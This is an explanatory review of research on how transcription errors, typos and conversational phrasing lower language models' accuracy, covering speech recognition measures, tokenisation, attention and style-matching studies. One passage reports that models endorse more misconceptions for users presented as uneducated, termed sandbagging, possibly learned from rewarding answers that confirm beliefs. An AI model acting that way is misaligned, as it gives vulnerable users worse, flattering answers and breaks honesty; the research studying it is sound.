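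A single wrong character in a transcript can change the meaning of a question. Each character in written Korean represents a whole syllable, and many words of Chinese origin have one-syllable parts, so one wrong character can produce a different word. In one example, "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?" became a question about the calendar of the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts that differed from the original by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.7 on these, compared with 81.9 on the correct text of the full set. The 17-point gap is only a rough estimate of the errors' effect, because the two scores cover different sets of questions, and questions that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to answer.

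### Why word error rate predicts harm poorly

"Feet down" has a word error rate of 50% because one of its two words is wrong. If that were the only mistake in a 40-word message, the rate would be 2.5%, but the heating would still be set wrongly. A transcript can also become more useful while its word error rate gets worse. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which studies speech affected by weak or poorly controlled muscles, one method of correcting transcripts improved every measure of meaning and task success but raised the word error rate. The paper attributes such disagreements between measures largely to formatting differences that don't affect meaning.

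Pulikodan and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, propose directly measuring how often transcription errors change a language model's answers. One model writes as many questions as it can about the correct text. A second model answers each question twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. A third model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The answer error rate is the share of pairs that differ in meaning.

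On recordings of political speeches, a recogniser with a word error rate of 44.1% had an answer error rate of 47.2%, and one with a word error rate of 17.8% did only slightly better, at 43.7%. On audiobook recordings, a recogniser that got 2.8% of words wrong changed 26.4% of the answers, slightly more than the 25.4% changed by one that got 4.4% of words wrong. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that different recognisers tend to fail on the same rare words, which language models often can't restore.

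That reversal could be chance, because it is a difference of one point on 250 recordings. It is also odd that a quarter of the answers changed when fewer than three words in a hundred were wrong. Some answers would probably have changed even if the model had been given the same text twice. Pulikodan and colleagues don't report how many, so much of the 26% may have nothing to do with transcription. In a third set of recordings, the two measures mostly agreed. Larger versions of Whisper cut the word error rate from 14.8% to 5.6%, and the share of changed answers fell from 24.8% to 14.8%. Word error rate is a poor way to choose between two good recognisers, though it can tell a good one from a bad one.

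Other proposed replacements count only the errors that matter. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of names, medical terms and similar items that contain any transcription error. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) describes a meaning error rate, which weights each error by its effect on meaning in a particular field. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses the simplest test, which is whether a system could still carry out the speaker's request. "Feet down" would fail this test. Each measure depends on someone deciding what matters, though. For example, a dropped "not" wouldn't affect the entity error rate, because "not" isn't a name or a term.

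### Why artificial homophones look harmless

Some researchers imitate mishearing by swapping words for others that sound the same, which has almost no effect on accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' tests, these swaps lowered it by a relative 0.4%. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, found a similarly small effect in Japanese, where people type the sound of a word and can then pick the wrong written form. Across eleven models and 384 multiple-choice questions, such mistakes lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 60.5%. Hitting a wrong key, which often produced a meaningless string, lowered it to 54.2%.

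These results don't show that models cope well with mishearing. Hu and colleagues swapped at most three words per question and never changed number words, and they say the small loss may only reflect how mild the test was. Mibayashi and Ohshima drew their swaps from a prepared list, and the swapped word often didn't matter. In a question about which Nintendo console, as of 2024, has a controller with eight buttons, "currently" became "original sin", which is also pronounced *genzai*. The model could answer the question without that word.

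Speech recognisers are more likely to get rare words wrong, such as names and technical terms, and the question may be about one of those words. They also tend to choose words that fit together, which makes the mistake harder to spot. A mistaken "original sin" is plainly out of place in a question about Nintendo, but a mistaken "first dynasty" reads naturally in a question about history.

### What people find hard to transcribe

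Some speech is hard for both people and recognition systems to transcribe. In *What the Filler?* (Wepner, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), 54 native speakers and nine recognition systems transcribed 46 disfluent utterances from real conversations in Austrian German. The people got 9.2% of the words wrong on average and the systems 19.3%, although five of the systems did better than several of the people.

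Largely the same things caused errors in both groups, including short words, fast speech and pronunciations far from the standard. Fillers made no overall difference. When the researchers replaced the "äh" in a recording with background hiss of the same length, the surrounding words were no easier to transcribe. Errors were more common when a pause interrupted a sentence, as in "because that's, uhm, they drive you all the way up". Among words with at least one correctly transcribed neighbour, 5.0% were wrong when the pause interrupted a sentence, compared with 3.3% when it followed a complete one. This is similar to Hu and colleagues' finding that phrasing does more harm than fillers, but here the harm occurs earlier, during transcription.

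Errors also came in clusters. About 10% of all words were wrong, but 46% of words next to another error were wrong. Isolated homophone swaps don't reproduce this clustering. When a recogniser gets a word wrong, it often also gets the neighbouring words wrong, and a language model would need those to guess the original.

### Cascades compared with speech models

A speech model works without a transcript, so a transcription error can't remove the crucial word, and this seems to help in noise. Jung and Choi compared a cascade with a speech model built on the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the worst noise level, the speech model kept 74% of its score on clean audio and the cascade kept 64%. The speech model's raw lead in noise overstates the benefit, because it already scored 85.0 on clean audio, compared with 81.9 for the cascade's language model given perfect text. Choi and colleagues,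 who used models from the same family, also found that speech models usually understood the general request better in noise, but were less reliable on exact details. For example, when someone asked for rap music, the speech model chose rock, while the cascade got it right.

The result is different for disfluent speech. Liu and colleagues tested 22 speech models on 2,300 synthetic-speech questions for each kind of disfluency or background sound, and compared them with a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. The table shows the share of its normal accuracy that each system kept. GPT-4o-audio is OpenAI's speech model from the same family as GPT-4o.

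| Disturbance | Average of 22 speech models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Repetition ("ca-ca-capital") | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Self-correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated talk before the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Average of all nine disturbances | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

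The cascade did better on average, but the comparison is uneven because most of the speech models contain much smaller language models than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-audio did better than the cascade on fillers, pauses and repetition, and its average is low only because it failed in white noise. The best speech model, Kimi-Audio, kept 0.98 of its accuracy overall. Repeated sounds, which are common in stuttering, lowered accuracy much more than repeated words did. The speech models kept 0.95 of their accuracy when whole words were repeated and 0.65 when the repeated sound could be anywhere in a word.

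The low score for unrelated talk combines two distinct groups, because each model kept either less than 0.3 of its accuracy or more than 0.85. Liu and colleagues think the failing models fixate on the false start. These models may instead never receive the question. Many of them use Whisper's audio component, which processes 30 seconds at a time, and a model that discards the rest could miss a question at the end. Most of the failing models did well when the question came before the unrelated talk.

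*Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (Okocha, Grant and Liu, 2026) tested systems on real recordings of 22 children who stutter, each talking with an adult. The systems judged whether a written statement about what the child had said was supported, contradicted or neither. The best cascade was right 73.9% of the time and the best speech model 68.1%. This gap is roughly a dozen answers out of about 200 (the paper gives both 186 and 207 as the total), so it could be chance. The choice of language model mattered more, with accuracy ranging from 46.9% to 73.9% on the same Whisper transcripts.

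Average accuracy didn't fall steadily as disfluency increased, although the paper's abstract states that performance falls significantly. Across four groups of recordings, ordered from least to most disfluent, average accuracy was 54%, 57%, 66% and 53%. Each group had only six or seven recordings.

### Much larger gaps on reasoning tests

Some comparisons of typed and spoken reasoning report far bigger losses than any of these. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted 2,931 questions from existing tests so that a synthetic voice could read them aloud. On 115 competition maths problems, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1% in speech.

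Mishearing probably explains very little of that gap. The two scores come from different models, and the voice model has to start speaking within seconds. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 10.4% on the same problems in text. Lin and colleagues also built a cascade in which software transcribed the question, GPT-5 solved it and a second language model reworded the solution for speech. The cascade scored 59.1%. Mishearing could explain at most the remaining 15.7 points, and the researchers attribute most of those to the second model, which introduced contradictions when it rephrased the reasoning. Part of the difference may also be chance, since GPT-5's score in text dropped to 63.5% at a higher effort setting.

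*τ-Voice* (2026) gave voice agents the same tasks as text agents, in areas such as retail and telecoms. The voice agents completed between 42% and 68% of the tasks with clean audio and between 29% and 43% with realistic audio, compared with 82% for GPT-5 in text. For most providers, completion fell more between text and clean audio than between clean and realistic audio, although mishearing should be rarest with clean audio. As in Lin and colleagues' test, the voice and text agents used different models, so the drop from text to clean audio can't be attributed to speech alone.

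## The case that the model misreads the question

When transcription software writes "feet" for "heat", the language model never receives the original request. But a person can usually still read a message with typos or spoken phrasing, so anyone who blames misreading has to explain why a model would find it hard. The argument is that typos break up the tokens a model relies on, which disturbs how it combines information, and that run-on spoken sentences lead it to connect facts wrongly.

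### Damaged tokens

For 18 kinds of alteration, Hu and colleagues measured the share of the clean question's tokens that survived and the share of the altered question's tokens that were new. The share that survived correlated strongly with the change in accuracy, at +0.79 (0 means no relationship and +1 a perfect one). The share that were new correlated with it only weakly, at −0.28.

| Alteration | Original tokens kept | Average change in accuracy (points) |
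|---|---|---|
| Words swapped for homophones | 99.0% | −0.3 |
| Question moved to the front | 95.7% | −1.8 |
| Fillers added | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| Some small words removed | 94.2% | −0.2 |
| Heavy dictation rewrite | 52.1% | −15.3 |

The heavy rewrite is an extreme case, but leaving it out raises the correlation to +0.82. Hu and colleagues name two exceptions. Fillers dilute the original tokens without removing them, and moving the question changes only the order. The exceptions matter because removing small words destroys slightly more tokens than adding fillers does, yet barely reduces performance.

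A correlation across 18 alterations doesn't show that losing tokens causes the errors, because alterations that destroy many tokens also change other things. The heavy rewrite reorders the facts and sometimes changes the meaning. A message with more damaged words also looks more careless, so the learned-shift explanation would predict much the same pattern for typos.

Two results favor misreading. First, the heavy rewrite did the most damage, even among the versions that had passed the meaning check. Its text is tidy and grammatical, so a model that simply put less work into careless-looking questions should have handled it well. Second, when typos changed the same share of characters (15.7%), replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Both kinds of text look sloppy, but only replacement removes letters that the model needs to work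 out the word. On GSM8K, however, Zhu and colleagues found that swapped letters did more harm than neighbouring-key errors, perhaps partly because their swaps could change numbers.

It is possible to damage the tokens without changing a single letter. A model's token list usually allows several ways to cut up the same text, so "cat" can be one token or "c" followed by "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models correctly spelled questions cut at random places or into single characters. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

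| Model | Normal tokens | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

Unfamiliar tokens therefore do some harm by themselves, which the correlation alone couldn't establish. But splitting a question into characters destroys nearly all of its original tokens, and Qwen still kept 90.8% of its performance across 20 tests. So a model can recover most of a question's meaning without the original tokens, provided the letters are still there. Token survival probably predicts accuracy in Hu and colleagues' data because their alterations usually remove letters or words along with the tokens.

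Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the models could read the oddly cut words. Llama-3.1-8B repeated them correctly 92.0% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word cut in an unusual way, it identified the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing. Models without chat training imitated the mistakes they seemed to find, with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". So a model can recognise a word and still treat it as misspelled, which could explain some of the loss in the table.

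### How a model puts a split word back together

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Attention lets a token's hidden state take in information from the tokens before it. Those tokens get weights that add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. In Miguel's problem, attention can connect "he" with "Miguel" and "30 sheets" with "pad". It can also join the pieces of a split word.

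Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for this joining directly. They gave models questions split into single characters and searched the hidden states for the original whole-word tokens. On an easy science test, they found 97% of those tokens in the best layer for Gemma-2-9B, 70% for Llama-3.2-3B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B.

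They then tested whether the models used the rebuilt words. Accuracy fell substantially when they subtracted each word's representation from the hidden states starting at an early layer. Starting at a late layer made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the word. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers also reduced accuracy and the number of words rebuilt.

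This is causal evidence that models read split words by reassembling them, but all the words were spelled correctly. A typo should make reassembly harder, since "hap" and "yp" don't spell "happy" when joined. But the number of words reassembled doesn't explain why some models cope better than others. Qwen2.5-7B reassembled the fewest of the three and lost only 2.3 points on the science test, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. Within a family, larger models did better. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 24.5 points, and the one with 3 billion lost 6.7.

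Some of this tolerance develops during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked an OLMo model through training and found that typos and unusual ways of splitting text into tokens moved its hidden states away from their values on clean text. The shift shrank as training went on in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew.

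### Attention to damaged words

Zhu and colleagues argue that broken words also draw attention away from the rest of the question. They measure this with a diversion ratio:

Diversion ratio = attention on damaged tokens ÷ attention on all tokens

The ratio ranged from 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 24.1% in Qwen3.5-9B when 10% of the words had neighbouring-key errors, and from 10.1% to 30.7% with swapped letters. It never exceeded 2.5% with fillers. In one GSM8K problem, 67% of Llama's attention in four of its middle layers went to damaged tokens, and its answer changed from 14, the correct answer, to 4.

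That problem is far from typical. Any word receives some attention, so the ratio means little without a comparison with clean text. Zhu and colleagues provide one in a check on a later experiment, where the damaged words received 12.1% of attention, up from 7.9% for the same words in clean text. Most of the attention still went elsewhere.

The amount of attention diverted also doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen's ratio for neighbouring-key errors was three times Llama's, but Qwen lost 14 points on GSM8K and Llama lost 18. Llama diverted less attention on GSM8K than on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, but lost more accuracy. Zhu and colleagues argue that the harm depends on whether the rest of the question can make up for the damaged word, which it rarely can when the word is a number.

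Some of the extra attention may be useful. When the researchers reduced attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended word, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings. But the method selected tokens for their unusual hidden states, not because they were known typos, so it may also have reduced attention to intact names and numbers.

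### Broken tokens or just more tokens

Typos break up a question's words but also make it slightly longer, and the extra length might be the problem. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 GSM8K problems in five versions. One version had neutral words added to match the length of the versions with typos. Fragmentation is the number of new tokens divided by the length of the clean question.

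| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring key | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues point out that neighbouring-key errors did more harm than padding of the same length, but the gap is only 2 points, or ten problems, and could easily be chance. Swapping letters broke up just as many tokens as neighbouring-key errors, yet accuracy was higher than with harmless padding, which directly contradicts the argument. They acknowledge that this result doesn't fit.

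They rely instead on a larger analysis of 4,160 answers that models had got right when the questions had no typos. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds that the answer would become wrong by 1.93, or by 2.84 after they accounted for the change in length. This is much better evidence that length isn't to blame, but weaker evidence that fragmentation is, because the analysis combines questions with typos in anywhere from 5% to 30% of their words. Questions with more typos are more fragmented, but they have also lost more information and look more careless.

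A small test with Llama-3.3-70B shows that fragmentation alone isn't enough to cause harm. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of software that reads scanned pages, which confuses characters that look alike. On 100 GSM8K problems, these errors produced a fragmentation of 0.154, and accuracy was 93%, compared with 95% on clean text. Swapped letters produced a fragmentation of only 0.048, but accuracy fell to 79%. The researchers suggest that scanning errors create familiar pieces and swapped letters create strange ones. Swapped digits that changed the problem could also explain some of the difference.

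### Restoring the attention, the words or both

The most ambitious experiment in this part of the case copies pieces of a clean run into a run with typos. Zhu and colleagues gave each of four models 100 GSM8K problems with letters swapped in 10% of the words. In one condition, they made the model distribute its attention as it had over the clean question, but left the misspelled tokens in place. In another, they kept the attention pattern from the misspelled question and replaced the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model starts with for each token, with those of the clean words. In the last, they restored both. They scored each repair by how much of the lost accuracy it regained:

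Recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with typos) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A recovery of 100% would mean the model returned to its clean score, and a negative figure means the repair made the score worse. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Problems lost to typos | Clean attention | Clean content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | +56% (+24 to +88) | +71% (+41 to +103) |
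| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to +10) | +25% (−8 to +56) | +54% (+17 to +94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +45% (+9 to +79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | +21% (−100 to +83) | −50% (−300 to +18) |

With clean attention alone, Llama got another 14 problems wrong. Clean content alone recovered 19, and the two together recovered 24. If the repairs worked independently, their effects would roughly add up, and the recovery would have been about 15% instead of 71%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content depend on each other, since attending to the right word doesn't help if that word is garbled.

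The intervals are very wide. Llama's intervals for restoring content alone and for restoring both content and attention overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't establish that restoring attention as well helps that model. For Qwen, restoring both lowered the score, though the interval includes zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute Qwen's extreme figures to the small number of problems it lost, each of which accounts for about 7 percentage points of recovery. Qwen3.5 also uses ordinary attention in only some of its layers, which may have limited what the researchers could restore.

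The harm from clean attention alone is hard to interpret, because processing one text with the attention pattern of another puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Restoring both is nearly the same as giving the model the clean question. It restores the correct numbers and the original words but also removes everything that looked careless, so the learned-shift explanation would predict a recovery too. The same objection applies to a simpler test in which the researchers restored the original tokens. It applies less to their finding that typos in irrelevant sentences do little harm, since those sentences also look careless.

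### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

If models repair typos internally, some of their parts might specialise in it. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted stray characters into important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

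Tsuji and colleagues compared three versions of each definition: the clean one, the misspelled one, and a correctly spelled one split into as many tokens as the misspelled one. They then scored each neuron, a small unit inside a layer that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. The score was the neuron's response to the misspelled version minus the stronger of its responses to the other two. It therefore measures the response to the misspelling itself, beyond the effect of unusual tokens. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and switched them off.

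| Model | All neurons on: clean / misspelled | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% | 83% / 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% / 92% | 98% / 92% | 86% / 80% |

Clean accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers used only words that each model got right. Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones, but accuracy fell about as much on clean definitions as on misspelled ones. These neurons seem to help with reading words in general, and a misspelled word may activate them more strongly.

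All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, which combine information from across the text. Tsuji and colleagues take this as a sign that models use the wider context to correct typos. In Gemma 2, typo neurons were more common in the layers just before the middle when the model handled the typo successfully than when it failed.

The results for attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer, are weaker. The heads that changed most in response to typos spread their attention more widely instead of concentrating it on particular tokens. This fits poorly with the idea that fragments capture attention, although the two studies used different measures and tasks. Switching off these heads did more harm than switching off random heads in the smallest Gemma model, but less in the two larger ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy on misspelled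 definitions fell from 95% to 67% with these heads switched off and to 33% with random heads switched off.

Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a single task, and their method can't distinguish parts of the model that repair typos from parts that typos disrupt. The study does show that models distinguish misspellings from unusual tokens. That result is consistent with misreading, but also with a learned change in how the model answers, because such a change would require the model to detect the misspelling.

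### Fillers and sentence structure

Damaged tokens can't fully explain why speech lowers accuracy, because spoken phrasing mostly uses ordinary, correctly spelled words. Fillers don't explain the rest. The filler test by Hu and colleagues gave the same result over all six benchmarks as on GSM8K. Adding fillers to written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from conversational questions didn't raise it. Conversational questions scored 4.59 points below the clean versions when they included fillers and 4.80 points below when they didn't, a difference well within chance.

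Hu and colleagues infer that the loss has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Adding fillers to a clean question can cause a loss, but when the sentences also run together, removing only the fillers leaves that problem in place. Alternatively, some questions may be so fragile that almost any disturbance makes the model fail them, and a second adds little.

Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that fillers play a limited part. They received only 1.7% of attention in the conversational versions of 80 questions, up from 0.3%. The hidden states in the last layer moved about three times as far from their clean values with conversational phrasing as with prepared-talk phrasing.

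The main difference between those two styles is how they divide up the facts. Clean questions and their prepared-talk versions both average 2.4 full stops. The conversational versions average 0.8, and deleting their fillers raises that only to 0.9. Prepared-talk phrasing lowers accuracy about half as much as conversational phrasing does. The punctuation marks themselves matter less, since removing them and the capitals from a well-written question does less harm than conversational phrasing. Having each fact in its own sentence seems to be what helps the model.

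One result counts against this account. A light dictation rewrite brought the average number of full stops back up to 1.5, but accuracy on GSM8K was still 6.6 points below the clean score, no better than with the raw conversational version. The rewriting model may have introduced errors, as only 83% of its versions passed the meaning check. It also kept some of the chaining. Its version of Miguel's problem is a single sentence that begins with "if" and joins the facts with "and".

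### The DVD problem

One GSM8K problem shows what such a misreading looks like. It says that "a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks". One DVD has been played 356 times and another 135 times, and the question is how many plays remain in total. Given the clean text, Llama-3.1-8B applied the limit to each DVD:

(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 644 + 865 = 1,509

In the conversational version, the limit appeared in the middle of a long chain of clauses. Llama applied it once, to the pair:

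1,000 − (356 + 135) = 1,000 − 491 = 509

The arithmetic is correct both times, but the second calculation solves a different problem. In another case, a woman "gave an equal amount to her four kids". She gave them books, but in the run-on version the model took the amount to mean dollars.

Hu and colleagues sorted the 20 failures that they had read by hand, all from a single run of Llama, by what went wrong.

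| What went wrong | Problems |
|---|---|
| A fact attached to the wrong thing, or dropped | 11 |
| The final question lost | 5 |
| The reasoning went off track | 1 |
| The rewrite had changed the meaning | 3 |
| An arithmetic slip | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence for misreading because it shows the mistakes themselves and not just their number, but the sample is very small. None of the 20 failures was an arithmetic slip, but such slips could still make up as much as about 14% of failures, and larger models may fail in other ways. Some of the 20 may also be due to chance, since at the average rate seven or eight answers in 200 would go from right to wrong with no change in the question.

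Hu and colleagues also didn't classify the mistakes Llama makes on clean questions, so there is no baseline for comparison. If those mistakes are mostly misattached facts too, spoken phrasing may just make the model's usual errors more frequent, for whatever reason.

The five lost final questions are the most ambiguous, because the model worked out every intermediate quantity correctly and then gave the wrong one as its answer. It may have lost track of the question at the end of a long chain of clauses, or it may have stopped too soon, as it would if it worked out that Miguel uses 60 sheets a week but never calculated the monthly total. Even the DVD mistake is one that a capable student might make by skimming. The 20 problems are good evidence that Llama misread the problems rather than miscalculating, but a model that reads carelessly because the text looks careless could make the same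 mistakes.

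## The case that the model has learned to answer such text differently

The learned-shift explanation is that a model understands a mistyped question but has learned to answer it differently. Researchers test this by changing how a request is written, or who seems to be writing it, while keeping it perfectly legible. These changes mostly affect the tone, style or advice in a model's answers. There is much less evidence that typos make a model do less work.

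### How a model could learn the habit

Before a company turns it into an assistant, a language model learns to predict how texts continue, a stage called pretraining. To predict the reply to a question on a web forum, it helps to recognise what kind of exchange it is. If a model treated every exchange as either careful or careless, its chance of giving a right answer would be:

P(right) = P(careful) × P(right | careful) + P(careless) × P(right | careless)

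The vertical bar means "given". Suppose replies are right 90% of the time in careful exchanges and 60% of the time in careless ones. If a clean question has an 80% chance of belonging to a careful exchange, the model answers correctly 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time. If typos cut that chance to 50%, accuracy falls to 75%, even if the model doesn't misread the question. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that careless questions get worse replies, though plenty of experts answer sloppy questions well.

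Early evidence for such a habit came from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that completed code a person had started. When the existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt asked for correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. This could be because larger models are better at recognizing poor code and continuing in the same way. Misreading should have produced the opposite trend, since larger models generally read better.

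A bug in code is a stronger cue that mistakes will follow than a typo in a question is. A programmer who has made one mistake will probably make another, so a good prediction of their next line includes more mistakes. In a conversation, one person asks and another answers, so the asker's spelling is weak evidence of the answer's quality.

After pretraining, companies train models further to give answers that people rate highly, which could teach them to answer users who seem uneducated differently. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) describes an experiment in which Perez and colleagues (2022) introduced the user as either very educated or very uneducated. Models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated, which Perez and colleagues called "sandbagging". The suggested cause, still a conjecture,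 is that people who know little about a topic give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings would reward a model for telling them what they expect to hear. The experiment used only one set of questions and had no baseline without a description of the user.

### Four kinds of change

The claim that a model treats careless writers differently may mean any of four things. Suppose a patient types "ive got a rahs on my arms, is it the new pills".

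| Kind of change | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Less effort | Consider only one possible cause of the rash |
| Different tone | Give the same advice in shorter, friendlier sentences |
| Different guess about who is asking | Assume the patient has little education and leave out the risks of the drug |
| Reasonable inference | Take the hurried message as a sign of worry and start with the warning signs |

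A different tone may do no harm, and a reasonable inference about the user can improve the answer, just as a good doctor pays attention to how patients express themselves. These changes can overlap, because a model that takes someone to be uneducated might also do less work for them. An experiment that measures only answer length can't distinguish between the changes.

### Typos make advice shorter, with the same content

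*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* is the most direct test of typos. It is an unsigned 2026 draft on the website of Bradly Stadie, a statistician at Northwestern University, who lists what appears to be the same study under a new title, with Youngmin Ko as first author. The researchers wrote as ten imaginary applicants, in fields such as law, medicine and fine arts, asking for advice on where to apply to graduate school. They kept each applicant's grades, test scores and experience the same in every version.

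The wording of the requests ranged from simple to highly formal. Typos affected none, 5%, 12% or 20% of the eligible words. Some versions contained wrongly chosen words, such as "except" for "accept" or "could of" for "could have". GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small answered every version three times, giving 17,275 usable answers. Another model rated the tone and specificity of the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the requests, so its ratings couldn't simply reflect the quality of the user's writing. The table shows the estimated difference between the two ends of each range.

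| Change to the request | Answer length | Schools named | Specificity | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos: none to 20% of words | −27 words | No clear change | No clear change | +0.08 |
| Wrong words: none to 5–7 | −13 words | No clear change | No clear change | +0.06 |
| Wording: simple to highly formal | +24 words | −1.3 | −0.43 | No clear change |

Typos made the answers shorter, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of less effort, but the shorter answers weren't necessarily worse. They named as many schools, of the same average prestige, and were just as specific. The missing words may have been padding, which a person typing in a hurry might not want. In the programming test described earlier, Claude Haiku and Opus also wrote less as typos increased, and the shorter output was not in itself a sign of worse work.

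The result for formal wording is another reason not to judge answers by their length, because those answers were longer but named fewer schools. However, the finding of fewer schools depends on a statistical adjustment. The most formal requests averaged about 162 words and the others about 115, so the researchers estimated the results for requests of equal length. Without the adjustment, formal requests got slightly more schools. The results for typos hardly depend on the adjustment, because a typo doesn't change the number of words.

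The warmer tone is real, but a reader would find it hard to notice a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The study shows little sign of reduced effort and no sign that the models judged the applicants less favorably. The models recommended equally prestigious schools to applicants who wrote "could of" and to those who hit the wrong key, even though the first group may look less educated. But every request included the applicant's grades, which are much better evidence than spelling. Without such facts, a model might rely more on the writing.

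Counting schools and rating specificity are crude ways to judge advice. An answer could name eight well-known universities that don't suit the applicant and still score well. No human raters checked the answers, and all four models were among their developers' cheaper ones.

The same researchers also tested the four models on questions with definite answers. On 100 GSM8K maths problems, adding typos to 20% of eligible words lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on average and by 1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. Typos had no clear effect on a science test or on questions about supplied passages. Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses in small open models. Part of the difference may come from the selection of problems, because the researchers kept only the 18% of GSM8K problems that a model could rewrite at every level of formality without changing the content. The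 models also got nearly all of these problems right. Still, if typos had made the models much less willing to work, some of the maths scores should have fallen further.

### Models match some features of the user's writing

People tend to adopt each other's way of speaking during a conversation, and models do something similar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o play 17 characters with different ways of talking and paired them to discuss what makes a good day. Nobody had told the model to adapt, but in the second half of a conversation, the characters were more likely to use sentence structures that their partner had used in the first half. For a structure of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22%, compared with 26% in recorded phone calls between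 people.

This is a change of style, with no sign of reduced effort. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), models likewise wrote plainer and less formal emails and job applications when the request used wording more common among women. The requests had no damaged words to misread. It is harder to say whether the models were matching the style or guessing the writer's gender, because either could produce plainer text.

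A model that adopts a user's style can be a problem for people who want help because they find writing difficult. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied this in *Lost in Translation*, using real requests for writing help, such as drafting an email or editing a text. They had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of skill. Five aspects of the English varied separately, each on a scale from 1 to 4: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation and formatting). They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open models.

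The models didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to give less organised answers to badly organised requests and to use limited vocabulary when the request did. Answers to weaker requests were also worse overall. Each extra point in the score for one aspect of the request was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times as large.

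Some of the weaker requests were also vaguer, because the instructions for the lowest level of content asked for vague or off-topic ideas. Even a human assistant making a full effort would have written a worse reply to them. Two people rated 100 of the translations for how well they kept the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5, so some meaning may have been lost. The lower quality of the replies could therefore come from less effort, from style matching or from a poorer request.

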